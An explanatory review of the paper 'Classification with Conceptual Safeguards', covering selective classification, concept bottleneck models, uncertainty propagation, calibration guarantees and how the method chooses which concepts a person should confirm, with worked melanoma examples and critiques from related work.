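# "Classification with Conceptual Safeguards" by Hailey Joren, Charles Marx and Berk Ustun

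## What the paper proposes and the ideas it builds on

A conceptual safeguard is a check on a machine-learning classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as "melanoma" and "no melanoma". The classifier abstains, or makes no prediction, when its confidence is too low. A person can then answer one or two simpler questions about the input so that the classifier can make a prediction. *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024) introduced the idea, and its opening figure applies it to a photograph of a skin lesion. The model first estimates how likely the lesion is to show each of several *concepts*, human-readable yes-or-no attributes such as dots, pigmentation or irregular blood vessels. From those estimates it calculates a 62% probability of melanoma. It needs 90% to give that answer, so it abstains. An expert then checks two of the concepts in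 the image, and with those results the model predicts "melanoma".

In a 2023 draft, Joren and colleagues give the values behind the figure, which start at 0.7 for dots, 0.3 for irregular blood vessels and 0.1 for pigmentation. The expert finds dots but no irregular vessels, so the first two values become 1 and 0, and the melanoma probability rises to 0.95. (The draft's caption has 0.91 instead, so the numbers are probably just illustrative, but both exceed the threshold.) The published caption describes the expert as confirming the "presence" of both concepts, which is a little misleading because confirming a concept in this paper means checking it, and the expert may find that it is absent. The expert checks the concepts but does not diagnose the lesion.

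Joren's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists Berk Ustun as doctoral adviser at the University of California San Diego, and Charles Marx was at Stanford University. Joren and colleagues presented the paper as a poster at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They did not post it to the preprint server arXiv until 7 November 2024. The only arXiv version lists ICLR as the place of publication.

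The aim shifted somewhat between the draft and the published paper. The draft names performance and interpretability as two obstacles to automating routine decisions and offers the safeguard as an answer to both. The published paper leads with safety, by which it means only that the model must reach a minimum accuracy on the predictions it gives. This standard counts a missed melanoma the same as a false alarm and does not account for what happens to a patient after a wrong answer.

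### Selective classification

Letting a classifier decline to make a prediction is an old idea. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), Chow studied machines that read printed characters and looked for the rule with the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. Chow returned to the problem in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The rule rejects an input when the probability of its most likely class is below a set threshold. Raising the threshold reduces errors but increases rejections. If the probabilities are correct, no other rule reaches the same error rate with fewer rejections. Chow assumed the probabilities were known, but a trained model only estimates them, so the safeguard needs its probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that they match how often the predicted events happen.

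Researchers now call this selective classification, and they formulate the problem in several ways. One is to assign a penalty to each abstention and minimise the total penalty. Another is to cap the share of abstentions, which, as *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) explains, suits cases where nobody can specify the penalty and rejected inputs can only be processed at a limited rate. In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) describe a third, the "bounded-improvement" model, which limits how often the given answers may be wrong and maximises the number of answers within that limit. Joren and colleagues pursue this third goal, although they call it "bounded abstention", the name of the capped version. The mistake matters little, since Franc and colleagues had already proved in the 2021 version of their paper that all three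 formulations lead to the same prediction strategy.

Two quantities carry the whole objective. *Coverage* is the share of inputs on which the model gives a prediction. *Selective accuracy* is the accuracy on those inputs alone. Write *y* for the true label, *ŷ* for the model's output and ⊥ for an abstention, and the task that Joren and colleagues set themselves is:

maximise Pr(*ŷ* ≠ ⊥), subject to Pr(*y* = *ŷ* | *ŷ* ≠ ⊥) ≥ α

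where α is the accuracy that the user demands. Suppose that 100 patients come in with skin lesions, and that the model answers on 60 and gets 57 right. Coverage is 60%. Selective accuracy is 57 out of 60, or 95%, and the other 40 patients see a dermatologist as they would have done anyway. Now suppose α is 90%. A model that answers on 70 and gets 64 right (about 91%) is *better* by this objective, though it makes twice as many mistakes, because it clears the bar and answers more often. One that answers on 80 and gets 70 right (87.5%) fails. So α is a floor, and the objective gives no credit for accuracy above it. Nor does it matter which mistakes the model makes: the three wrong answers among the first 60 could all be missed cancers.

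The authors' case for letting a model abstain rests on the tasks being routine work that people can already do. A model that identifies birds with 80% accuracy may be of little use to conservationists in the field, and a hospital with a model that detects pneumonia with 95% accuracy may still need a doctor to look at each x-ray. If the model can pick out the cases on which it is reliable, the hospital can automate those and leave the rest to its doctors.

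### Concept bottleneck models

If a model can only abstain, an expert has to handle the whole of every case it rejects. Giving the expert a smaller task requires splitting the prediction into smaller questions. For this, Joren and colleagues use a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts from the input and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), revived this design from older work on recognising faces and animals.

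The model has two parts. The *concept detector* estimates the probability that each concept is present in the image. The *front-end model* turns concept values into a probability for the label. Joren and colleagues use a deep network for the detector and logistic regression, a weighted sum converted to a value between 0 and 1, for the front end.

Koh and colleagues tried the design on knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. Their interest was in what happens when somebody corrects a concept. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can change that one value, and the arthritis grade changes with it. Replacing just two predicted concepts with the true ones cut the typical error on the knee grades from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a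 scale from 0 to 3. (The true values came from the dataset's records. No radiologist sat at the machine.)

The bottleneck can reduce accuracy because the front end cannot use information that the concepts leave out. Accuracy did not fall on the knee task, but on the bird task an ordinary network got the species wrong 17.5% of the time, compared with 24.0% for the kind of concept model that Joren and colleagues later chose. The design has still caught on. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on it, two from 2020 and fifty from 2025.

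### Why the two parts train separately

How the front end is trained determines whether a person's corrections can be relied on to help. In *independent* training, the front end learns from the true concept values supplied by human annotators. In *sequential* training, it learns from the detector's predictions, including the mistakes. Koh and colleagues also tried *joint* training, in which both parts learn together and the detector may change its concepts in whatever way helps predict the label.

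Sequential training fits the front end to the detector's predictions, which are what it will receive in use, but this can make it respond wrongly when someone corrects a prediction. In an invented example, all melanomas in the training data have dots, and so do half of the harmless moles. Most of the melanomas are dark, and the detector is bad at seeing dots on dark lesions, so it gives these about 0.2. The harmless moles are pale, and the detector gives 0.9 to those with dots and 0.1 to those without, or 0.5 on average. A front end trained on these predictions learns that a *low* value for dots points to melanoma, which is a fair inference from its training data and gives decent predictions. But when a dermatologist sees the dots on a dark melanoma and correctly changes 0.2 to 1, the predicted probability of melanoma goes down.

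A front end trained on the true values would have learned that dots point towards melanoma, and the same correction would have moved its prediction in the right direction. Joren and colleagues choose independent training for this reason, and in the draft they call it a key requirement for any concept model in which people intervene. The experiments of Koh and colleagues support this choice. On the knee x-rays, the independent model did slightly worse than the others without intervention, but better than them once all ten concepts had their true values. One joint model, which Koh and colleagues had trained with far more weight on the label than on the concepts, made slightly more errors after they corrected its concepts.

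The reason for this is *leakage*, which occurs when concept predictions pass on information about the label beyond what the concepts mean. Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso (2022), in *Learn to explain yourself, when you can*, describe a demonstration by other researchers in which a concept model had to predict whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using only two concepts, "is a three" and "is a four". The training set contained no threes or fours, so the concepts should have been useless, but the model did substantially better than chance. Because a probability can take any value between 0 and 1, tiny differences in the prediction for "is a three" could encode information about whether the digit was odd or even. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) attributes leakage to passing on probabilities instead of yes-or-no values. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn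 as Intended?* (2021) had already found signs of leakage in jointly trained models.

A front end trained only on 0s and 1s has had no chance to learn such a code. But in use, the detector outputs values like 0.7, which the front end did not see in training. Joren and colleagues therefore average the front end's output over the possible yes-or-no combinations, weighted by the probability of each.

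Real sets of concepts are usually incomplete, and some designers deliberately allow leakage so that the extra information can restore lost accuracy. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied models with a side channel for this information. They proved that two conditions proposed in earlier work do not guarantee harmless leakage, because a true correction can still make the model's predictions worse, and by any amount. The safeguard has no side channel, so it avoids this danger but accepts the lost accuracy. A correction can still make its predictions worse if the detector is wrong about two concepts and the errors happen to cancel, since correcting one error leaves the other with nothing to offset it.

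### How the safeguard differs from similar designs

An ordinary selective classifier also abstains when its confidence is low. But it predicts the label directly from the image, so the dermatologist is left with the original question, "is this melanoma?". With the safeguard, the dermatologist is asked "are there dots?", and the model may then be able to predict the label. Asking people about concepts instead of the label is the paper's main addition to selective classification, and it helps only where the concepts are easier or cheaper to judge than the label. For example, a volunteer can often say whether a bird has a red wing without being able to name the species.

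Lockhart and colleagues also combine a concept bottleneck model with abstention. They wanted a model that could handle training data in which many examples had no concept labels. If none of its concept probabilities reaches 0.75, their model withholds the entire set of concepts, which serves as its explanation, and takes a label from a second output that bypasses the concepts. It therefore always gives a label, but sometimes without an explanation. The safeguard instead withholds the label and keeps the concepts visible, so that a person can work on them. This seems better for someone worried about wrong answers, because the bypass supplies a label when no concepts are given to explain it.

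Koh and colleagues first pictured the concept model with a radiologist at hand to correct its mistakes. Without a signal from the model, someone has to check the concepts on every x-ray to find those mistakes, so the hospital has automated very little. Verghese and colleagues make the same criticism of current models, some of which have hundreds of concepts. With a conceptual safeguard, people check only the cases on which the model has abstained, and within those only the concepts that a ranking method selects as likely to make a difference.

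In both versions of the paper, whether the model abstains depends only on the probability of the *label*. The draft can give a different impression because it describes a model that abstains when "concepts are not detected with adequate certainty". Suppose the detector is completely unsure about one concept, giving it a probability of 50%, and the other concepts are settled. If the front end would put melanoma at 96% with the concept present and 94% with it absent, the average is 95% and the model answers. If the two figures are 98% and 30%, the average is 64% and it abstains. The detector is equally unsure in both cases, but the concept changes the label probability much more in the second. The model can also abstain when there is no doubt about the concepts. If an expert confirms every concept, and lesions of that description turn out to be melanoma 70% of the time, a model with a 90% threshold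 will still abstain.

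## How the model decides when to abstain

For each input, the safeguard calculates the probability *p* that the label is "yes" and compares it with a threshold τ (tau), which the user sets between 0 and 0.5. Joren and colleagues define three cases:

- If *p* is below τ, the model answers "no".
- If *p* lies between τ and 1 − τ, the model abstains.
- If *p* is above 1 − τ, the model answers "yes".

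At τ = 0.1, the model answers only when its confidence in one answer exceeds 90%, so it abstains on the lesion with a 62% chance of melanoma. A larger τ narrows the band of probabilities where it abstains, so it answers more often and on weaker evidence. At τ = 0.5 it answers almost everything, and at τ = 0 it answers nothing. The caption under the paper's sketch of an accuracy-coverage curve reverses this, giving 100% coverage at τ = 0 and none at 0.5. The authors may have mixed two conventions, since the experiments in the 2023 draft by Joren and colleagues vary τ from 0.5 to 0.95, as if it were the required confidence. The published results support the formula over the caption, because coverage rises with τ.

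### What calibration guarantees

The threshold controls accuracy only if the probabilities are calibrated. Formally, for every value *t*,

Pr(*y* = 1 | *p* = *t*) = *t*

So 70% of the lesions to which the model assigns a 70% probability of melanoma must turn out to be melanoma. Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. If a quarter of a clinic's lesions are melanomas, a model that assigns every lesion a probability of 25% is perfectly calibrated, but at τ = 0.1 it always abstains. Joren and colleagues suggest calibrating both parts of the model after training with a standard method such as Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts raw scores into probabilities.

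Their Proposition 1, which they describe as a standard result, is that a model with calibrated label probabilities has a selective accuracy of at least 1 − τ. The proof is short:

1. Take all the inputs that share one probability *t* above 1 − τ. The model answers "yes" to all of them. By calibration a fraction *t* of them really are "yes", so its accuracy on them is *t*, which is more than 1 − τ.
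2. Take all the inputs that share a probability *t* below τ. The model answers "no", and a fraction 1 − *t* really are "no". Since *t* is less than τ, this accuracy is also more than 1 − τ.
3. Every input that the model answers belongs to one of these sets. Its overall accuracy is the average over the sets, weighted by their size, and an average of numbers above 1 − τ is itself above 1 − τ.

The accuracy guarantee is usually loose. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the model answers on 100 lesions, 40 with a predicted probability of 95% and 60 with a predicted probability of 2%. It will get about 38 of the first group and 59 of the second right, for an accuracy of 97%, although the proposition guarantees only 90%. It could also have answered on 20 more lesions at 80%, gotten about 16 of them right, and still had an overall accuracy of 94%. So a user who wants accuracy α can safely set τ to 1 − α, but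 the model will then often abstain more than the paper's objective requires.

### From uncertain concepts to one probability

Proposition 1 is about the final label probability, which neither part of the model produces alone. Because the front end learned only from 0s and 1s, the safeguard gets this probability by uncertainty propagation, the weighted average of the front end's output over all combinations of concept values. The method starts from an identity that always holds, in which **x** is the input and **c** runs over every possible combination of concept values:

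*p*(*y* | **x**) = Σ *p*(*y* | **c**, **x**) × *p*(**c** | **x**)

Two assumptions turn this into something the model can calculate. The first is that the label depends on the input only through the concepts: once you know which concepts a lesion has, the photograph tells you nothing more about melanoma. That allows *p*(*y* | **c**) to replace *p*(*y* | **c**, **x**), and the front end estimates exactly that. The second is that the concepts are independent given the input, so that learning whether this lesion has dots would not change the probability that it has irregular vessels. The probability of a combination is then the product of the separate concept probabilities, which come from the detector:

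*p*(*y* | **x**) = Σ *p*(*y* | **c**) × Π *p*(*c*ₖ | **x**)

Take the melanoma example with just two concepts, dots at 0.7 and irregular vessels at 0.3, and some invented values for the front end:

| Dots | Irregular vessels | Probability of the combination | Front end's melanoma probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.0105 |
| No | Yes | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.0540 |
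| Yes | No | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.4508 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.2037 |

The products add up to 0.719, so at τ = 0.1 the model abstains. A simpler design that rounded each concept to its more likely value would ignore the 30% chance that there are no dots, in which case melanoma is much less likely. It would use only the 0.92 probability of melanoma given "dots, no irregular vessels", which is above the threshold, and answer "melanoma". If 0.719 is right, it would be wrong on about 28% of lesions like this one while reporting 92% confidence.

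With *m* concepts there are 2^*m* combinations, so the front end runs 4 times here and 131,072 times for the 17 concepts in the paper's skin data. This is still quick because each run is only a weighted sum. Joren and colleagues call the added computation negligible in practice, but this can't be true of their bird data, where 112 concepts give about 5 × 10³³ combinations. For such cases they offer a Monte Carlo estimate, which draws a random yes or no for each concept according to its probability, runs the front end on the result, and averages the output over many repetitions. The draft used 10,000 draws, which keeps the typical sampling error to half a percentage point or less. An input very close to the threshold could still fall on either side of it by chance.

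### When the assumptions fail

The draft includes a caveat, missing from the published version, that the two assumptions "might not be met in practice". The first fails whenever the image contains a clue to the outcome that no concept covers, such as the size of the lesion. With a perfect detector, this would reduce coverage but not harm calibration, because the front end's probability for each combination of concepts would still match the average outcome for lesions with that combination. The problem is more serious with an imperfect detector. If blurred photographs come mostly from a clinic with sicker patients, the model will be unsure about the concepts in those photographs and will also underestimate the patients' risk.

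The guarantee can fail when the concepts are not independent. Suppose three concepts always occur together, and a label is positive exactly when all three are present. On some blurred images, there is a 40% chance that all three are present and a 60% chance that none is. The detector assigns each concept a probability of 0.4, which is perfectly calibrated, and the front end always predicts the correct label from the true concepts. Propagation multiplies 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 and gets 0.064. At τ = 0.1, the model predicts a negative label with an apparent confidence of 94%, but it is wrong on 40% of these images.

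Proposition 1 is still true here, but its premise is not, since inputs with a label probability of 0.064 are positive 40% of the time. Calibrating each part of the model does not guarantee that the whole model is calibrated, even if the concepts are independent given the image. Suppose the images are sharp enough for an expert to see whether all three concepts are present or none are. Each image then determines every concept, so the concepts are trivially independent given the image. But a weak detector that cannot distinguish the two kinds of image will assign each concept a probability of 0.4 on every image, which is still calibrated, and the product is still 0.064. The derivation needs the *exact* probability of each concept given the image, which is a much stronger requirement than calibration.

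Dependence between concepts can also cause needless abstentions. Joren and colleagues split seven skin annotations, some with several possible values, into 17 yes-or-no concepts, so some concepts exclude each other. Suppose a lesion certainly has one of two mutually exclusive patterns, each with probability 0.5, and either one makes melanoma 95% likely. The correct prediction is 95%, but propagation gives a quarter of the weight to "both" and a quarter to "neither", which are impossible. If the front end predicts 5% for neither and nearly 100% for both, the average is about 74% and the model abstains.

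Researchers in neurosymbolic learning, which combines neural networks with logical rules, have argued over the same assumption. In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) use the example of a traffic light whose red and green lamps are never on together. A model with a separate probability for each lamp cannot represent certainty that one of them is on combined with uncertainty about which. They prove that training such models to satisfy logical rules makes them overconfident. In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) reply that the overconfidence comes from applying the methods wrongly. Neither result transfers directly to the safeguard, because both concern training with logical rules and the safeguard's detector learns from labelled concepts instead. The traffic-light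 problem does transfer, because separate probabilities have this limitation however the model learned them.

Assuming independence is attractive mostly because it keeps the computation manageable. For 17 concepts, the detector has to supply 17 probabilities, while a full joint distribution would take 131,071. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) mentions intermediate options, such as mixing several independent models or using a Bayesian network, which records only selected dependencies.

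### Repairing the guarantee

One remedy is to calibrate the final output as well as the parts. Developers run the whole model on labelled images that it did not see in training, compare the label probabilities with the outcomes, and fit a correction. If only images like the blurred ones receive a probability of 0.064, the correction maps 0.064 to 0.4 and the model abstains. Proposition 1 then applies without either assumption about the concepts. The correction does not change how the model detects concepts, though. As *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out, a model can be well calibrated on its labels while detecting its concepts from spurious cues, which makes its explanations unreliable.

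The other remedy is to choose the threshold by counting mistakes, without treating *p* as a probability. Joren and colleagues recommend this for models that are not calibrated, citing a procedure from *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017). It needs only a score that ranks predictions by confidence. The procedure sorts a held-out set of labelled examples by that score and tries a series of cut-offs. At each one, it counts the mistakes among the examples above the cut-off and calculates the highest true error rate that is still plausible given that count. If this limit is below the user's target, it tries a looser cut-off; otherwise, it tries a stricter one. The user also chooses δ, the acceptable chance that the guarantee on the error rate fails, and the procedure divides δ among the cut-offs it tries.

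Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using about 5,000 images to set the threshold. They asked for at most 2% error with δ = 0.001. The resulting classifier labeled 85% of the test images and got 1.5% of those wrong.

Such guarantees are hard to obtain with small datasets. With 100 held-out examples and δ = 5%, the model would have to answer at least 47 of them without a mistake before the procedure could certify 90% accuracy. The melanoma dataset in the safeguard paper has 616 images in total, and most of them are used for training. A poor ranking also reduces coverage, because if confident answers are often wrong, the procedure has to reject many good ones along with them. Both remedies also assume that future inputs resemble the held-out ones, so they can fail with a new camera or a different mix of patients. Confirmation also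 changes the label probabilities, so the held-out data should include cases with confirmed concepts.

### An average can hide a group

Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only average accuracy across everyone the model answers for. If the model makes 900 predictions for one group of patients with 96% accuracy and 100 for another with 50%, its selective accuracy is 91%, which would satisfy a hospital that asked for 90%. The proof of Proposition 1 also applies within a single group, but only if the probabilities are calibrated within that group.

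Abstention can widen the gaps in accuracy between groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested models on five datasets of images and text. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models abstained more, but accuracy for the worst-served group fell on a task of judging hair colour from photographs of faces. On a language task, the worst-served group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% when the models answered half of the inputs, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

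Jones and colleagues give the example of a model that detects fluid around the lungs in chest x-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It then misses patients with fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet. Abstention removes the least confident predictions first, which helps when most mistakes are low-confidence. In groups like this one, many mistakes are high-confidence, so they remain while the model withholds low-confidence predictions that might have been right. Jones and colleagues had better results with models trained to minimise the error of the worst group. Those models were more evenly accurate across groups before abstaining, and abstention then helped every group, but the training requires knowing which group each example belongs to.

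Groups can also differ in how often they get an answer. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three models that classify pictures by matching them to text descriptions. They used photographs of land birds and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, and set the threshold so that the models would answer about 80% of the time. When they measured confidence by the gap between the two classes' scores, coverage for the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall figure. With two classes, this gap ranks inputs in the same order as the label probability that the safeguard uses. A different confidence score reduced the shortfall to between 4 and 6 points but slightly increased errors overall. On a second dataset, the same change raised the error rate in the worst group by 5 to 7 points, so they could not recommend any score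 in general. Their models have no concept layer, so the coverage differences in a safeguard could be larger or smaller.

Joren and colleagues acknowledge the problem, citing Jones and colleagues. They add that the source of a disparity may be hard to find in a concept model, since it could be the annotations, the choice of concepts or an interaction between them. They suggest that choosing suitable concepts for people to confirm might reduce the disparity, but they don't report results by group.

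### Ten models instead of one

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*. Many concept models can be about equally accurate on the same data while relying on different concepts, but the safeguard uses only one of these models. In their view, the uncertainty it measures by Monte Carlo sampling often reflects only "local variation around a single rationale".

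The underlying point seems logically right to me, because propagation accounts for the detector's uncertainty about the concepts but not for uncertainty about whether the detector or the front end has learned the right thing. It is a little unfair as a criticism of the sampling, which is a shortcut for the sum over concept combinations and was not meant to explore other models.

 

Their alternative trains ten concept models together on top of one shared network. A penalty discourages the models from making similar concept predictions, and each has to stay within about 1.5 percentage points of a reference model's accuracy on both concepts and labels. The ten then vote on the label. If the share of votes for the leading answer is below a threshold, the system abstains and asks an expert about a concept. It gives more weight to the models that had that concept right, counts the votes again,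 and continues until the vote is decisive or the budget for questions runs out. (Feng and colleagues also call their threshold τ, but it is the agreement required, so raising it produces *more* abstentions.)

In the voting system, the expert's answer only changes how much each model's vote counts, whereas in the original safeguard it replaces the predicted concept and the front end calculates a new label probability. If all ten models predict the same wrong label, no answer from the expert can change the result. Proposition 1 also has no equivalent for agreement between models. Nine votes out of ten do not imply 90% accuracy, because models trained on the same images can make the same mistake. Developers could still set the voting threshold on held-out data with the procedure of Geifman and El-Yaniv, which works with any ranking.

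Feng and colleagues compared their voting system with the original safeguard and with ten models that differed only in their random starting points. They used one class from each of two datasets. The first was dermatofibroma, a benign skin growth, from 10,015 images covering seven diagnoses, and the second was beavers, from a dataset covering 50 kinds of animal. They report that their system answered more often, asked fewer questions and was more accurate when it answered, across a range of thresholds and question budgets.

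That evidence is encouraging but narrow. The results appear only as plots and cover two of 57 classes. The skin images had no concept labels, so Feng and colleagues built 139 concepts from descriptions written by GPT-4 and used another model to match them to the images. The "expert" answers in that test therefore probably did not come from a dermatologist. Feng and colleagues also did not run the comparison on melanoma or on the bird photographs that Joren and colleagues used, although they used the same bird collection elsewhere in their paper.

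## How people confirm concepts, and what oversight that gives

Joren and colleagues call a person's check of a concept "confirmation". Most other papers use the term "intervention", which covers any change a person makes to a concept prediction. After each check, the model recalculates the label probability with that concept set to 1 or 0.

Having people check every concept would use up the time the model is meant to save. If the model abstains on 40 lesions and each has 17 concepts, there are 680 possible checks. Algorithm 1 in the paper picks the checks that look most worth a person's time.

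### Choosing what to check

The algorithm works on a whole batch of abstained cases at once:

1. The user gives each concept a cost, which can stand for time or expertise, and sets a confirmation budget for the batch.
2. For every concept on every abstained case, the algorithm calculates a *gain*, which measures how far the answer is likely to move the label probability.
3. It picks the case and concept with the highest gain, adds that check to the list for review, and subtracts the cost from the budget.
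4. It repeats step 3 with the remaining checks until the budget runs out or nothing is left to check.

This method is greedy, meaning it takes the best available option each time without planning ahead. Because all the cases share one budget, one lesion may get five checks and another none.

Write *q* for the detector's probability that the concept is present, *p*₁ for the label probability if it turns out to be present, and *p*₀ for the label probability if it turns out to be absent. Then:

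Gain = *q*(1 − *q*) × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

The first factor is largest when the detector gives the concept a probability of *q* = 0.5, and it shrinks to zero as *q* approaches 0 or 1. The second is large when the label depends heavily on the concept. Their product is the variance of the label probability after the check, which is the average squared distance the check will move it.

In the two-concept melanoma example, the detector gave dots a probability of 0.7 and irregular vessels 0.3, and the label probability was 0.719. The label probability becomes 0.935 if there are dots and 0.215 if there are none, so the gain from confirming dots is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.72², or 0.109. For irregular vessels, it becomes 0.859 if they are present and 0.659 if they are absent, so the gain is only 0.008. The detector is equally unsure about both concepts, but dots affect the label probability far more, so the algorithm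 puts them first on the list. At τ = 0.1, the model answers "melanoma" if the dermatologist finds dots and still abstains if not.

The algorithm calculates every gain from the detector's original probabilities and lists all the checks before anyone looks at an image, so it can't use the result of one check to decide whether another is worthwhile. If the dermatologist rules out dots, the gain for vessels rises from 0.008 to 0.064, and checking for them has a good chance of settling the case, because the melanoma probability falls to 0.05 if there are no irregular vessels. If the dermatologist finds dots, the model already makes a prediction and the second check is unnecessary.

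A large gain also doesn't mean that the check will end the abstention. Suppose the label probability is 0.85 and τ is 0.1, so the model needs more than 0.9 to answer "yes". Two concepts are available:

| Concept | Probability present | Label probability if present | Label probability if absent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.886 | 0.895 | 0.50 | 0.016 |

The algorithm picks B, and the model still abstains whatever the person answers. Checking A would have ended the abstention half the time. The formula scores concepts by how much confirming them could change the prediction, in either direction, and ignores where the threshold lies. Joren and colleagues write that confirmation will in principle always improve coverage, but checking B does so only if the budget allows another check afterwards.

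Costs play a smaller part than a reader might expect. The algorithm subtracts them from the budget but ignores them in the ranking, so a check that costs ten times as much as another comes first if its gain is slightly higher. (The printed loop also stops only when the budget falls below zero, so a budget of ten buys eleven checks at a cost of one each. That is easy to fix.)

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Ustun's group, changed most of this. Its method divides the score by the cost, recalculates after every answer, and stops as soon as the model can make a prediction. It also uses the difference between the two label probabilities instead of its square, which gives less weight to rare, extreme outcomes. With equal costs, it would pick A in the example above, though it still ignores the threshold.

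### Earlier rules for the same choice

Two earlier papers had already studied which concepts to ask people about. Joren and colleagues cite neither.

In *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) score each concept by adding the detector's uncertainty about it to its expected effect on the predicted label, then subtracting its cost. They tune the weights of these three terms on held-out data. Because the score includes cost, cost affects the order of the questions, which it does not in Algorithm 1. Each case has its own budget, and the system recalculates the scores after every answer.

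One part of their score would not work in a safeguard. As printed, it compares the current label probability with the *average* label probability after the answer. Uncertainty propagation makes these equal, so the score would be zero for every concept. In the melanoma example, the average is 0.7 × 0.935 + 0.3 × 0.215 = 0.719, the same as the current probability. The variance formula avoids this because it squares each possible change before averaging.

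Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several rules for choosing which concept a person should correct. The simplest picks the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5. On photographs of birds, this rule needed 12 corrected concepts to halve the error, while random choice needed 43. On skin images, the best rule was one that estimates how much the person's answer would change the label prediction, but its lead over random choice was smaller. No rule was best in every setting. On synthetic data, picking the concept expected to reduce uncertainty about the label the most was the best practical option in one setting and worse than random in another.

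Shin and colleagues also found that sharing a budget across a batch usually worked better than giving every case the same number of checks, which supports the shared budget in Algorithm 1. Their other results make the missing citation matter more. They had shown that random choice is easy to beat, but Joren and colleagues test their variance-based gain formula only against random choice. That comparison doesn't show whether the formula is any better than asking about the most uncertain concept.

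### What people oversee

Joren and colleagues claim three advantages for this arrangement. Nobody has to watch every prediction. People can check the flagged concepts offline because the list is complete before they start, so a dermatologist could go through a day's worth in one sitting. The checks may also need less expertise than the final decision, as when someone can recognise a bird's wing colour but not its species.

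The first two follow from the design, although working offline also prevents the algorithm from adapting to the answers. The third depends on the task. Chauhan and colleagues consulted specialists about chest x-rays and set costs of 1, 3 and 10 for easy, moderate and difficult findings. They suggest that a layperson can spot a fracture or a medical device, but that other findings need a nurse, a physician or a radiologist. Skin lesions look less promising, since clinicians supplied the concept labels in the melanoma data. Joren and colleagues did not measure how long any check takes or who can do it.

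The main limit of this oversight is that nobody reviews the model's confident errors. In the earlier example of 100 patients, the model answers for 60 and gets 57 right. People review only the other 40, so the three wrong answers go out unchecked. A model that looks for chest tubes instead of lung fluid would make many of its mistakes in these confident answers.

Confident errors can also go unchecked in the cases that people review. If the detector gives a concept a probability of 0.99, that concept's gain cannot exceed 0.0099, even if the label depends on it entirely. Concepts that the detector gets confidently wrong will therefore rarely reach the list for confirmation. A hospital could also have staff check a random sample of answered cases, which would at least let it estimate how often the detector makes such errors, but the paper does not include this step.

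### When the reviewer is wrong

The procedure treats every human answer as correct. Joren and colleagues state this assumption and restrict the method to "human-verifiable" concepts, which the experts can detect correctly. In their experiments, the answers come from the datasets' labels, so the simulated reviewer always agrees with those labels.

A modest rate of human error is enough to break the accuracy guarantee. Suppose a dermatologist is right about dots 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently of the detector. The detector gives dots a probability of 0.7, and the dermatologist reports seeing them. Combining the two gives a probability of about 90% for dots and 87% for melanoma, so at τ = 0.1 the model should still abstain. The safeguard instead sets the probability of dots to 1, computes a probability of 0.935 for melanoma, and answers "melanoma". The dermatologist would have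 to be right roughly 89% of the time to justify that answer.

Some questions cannot be answered from the image. Chauhan and colleagues show a photograph of a bird with closed wings and its tail in shadow, and their system asks about the wing shape and the tail colour. They present this as a strength because the detector cannot work out the answers, but a volunteer looking at the same photograph couldn't either. The simulation has answers only because researchers usually give every bird of a species the attributes that most of its members have, as Joren and colleagues did with their bird data.

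Shin and colleagues tested the common practice of marking a feature as absent when the reviewer can't see it. They used only bird photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so the checks should have changed nothing. Instead, the error rate rose to more than seven times its original level. Reviewers therefore need a way to answer "I can't tell", but the safeguard only accepts 0 or 1.

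In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) let people give a probability instead. In their tests with simulated uncertainty on chest x-rays and handwritten digits, models trained on definite labels benefited much less from uncertain answers. Training on uncertain labels restored much of the benefit, although too much uncertainty in training did harm. Joren and colleagues cite this work only to exclude concepts that people are uncertain about. Their safeguard might cope better without retraining, because propagation accepts any probability. If the dermatologist is 80% sure of dots after considering everything, including the detector's estimate, the melanoma probability becomes 0.791 and the model correctly abstains.

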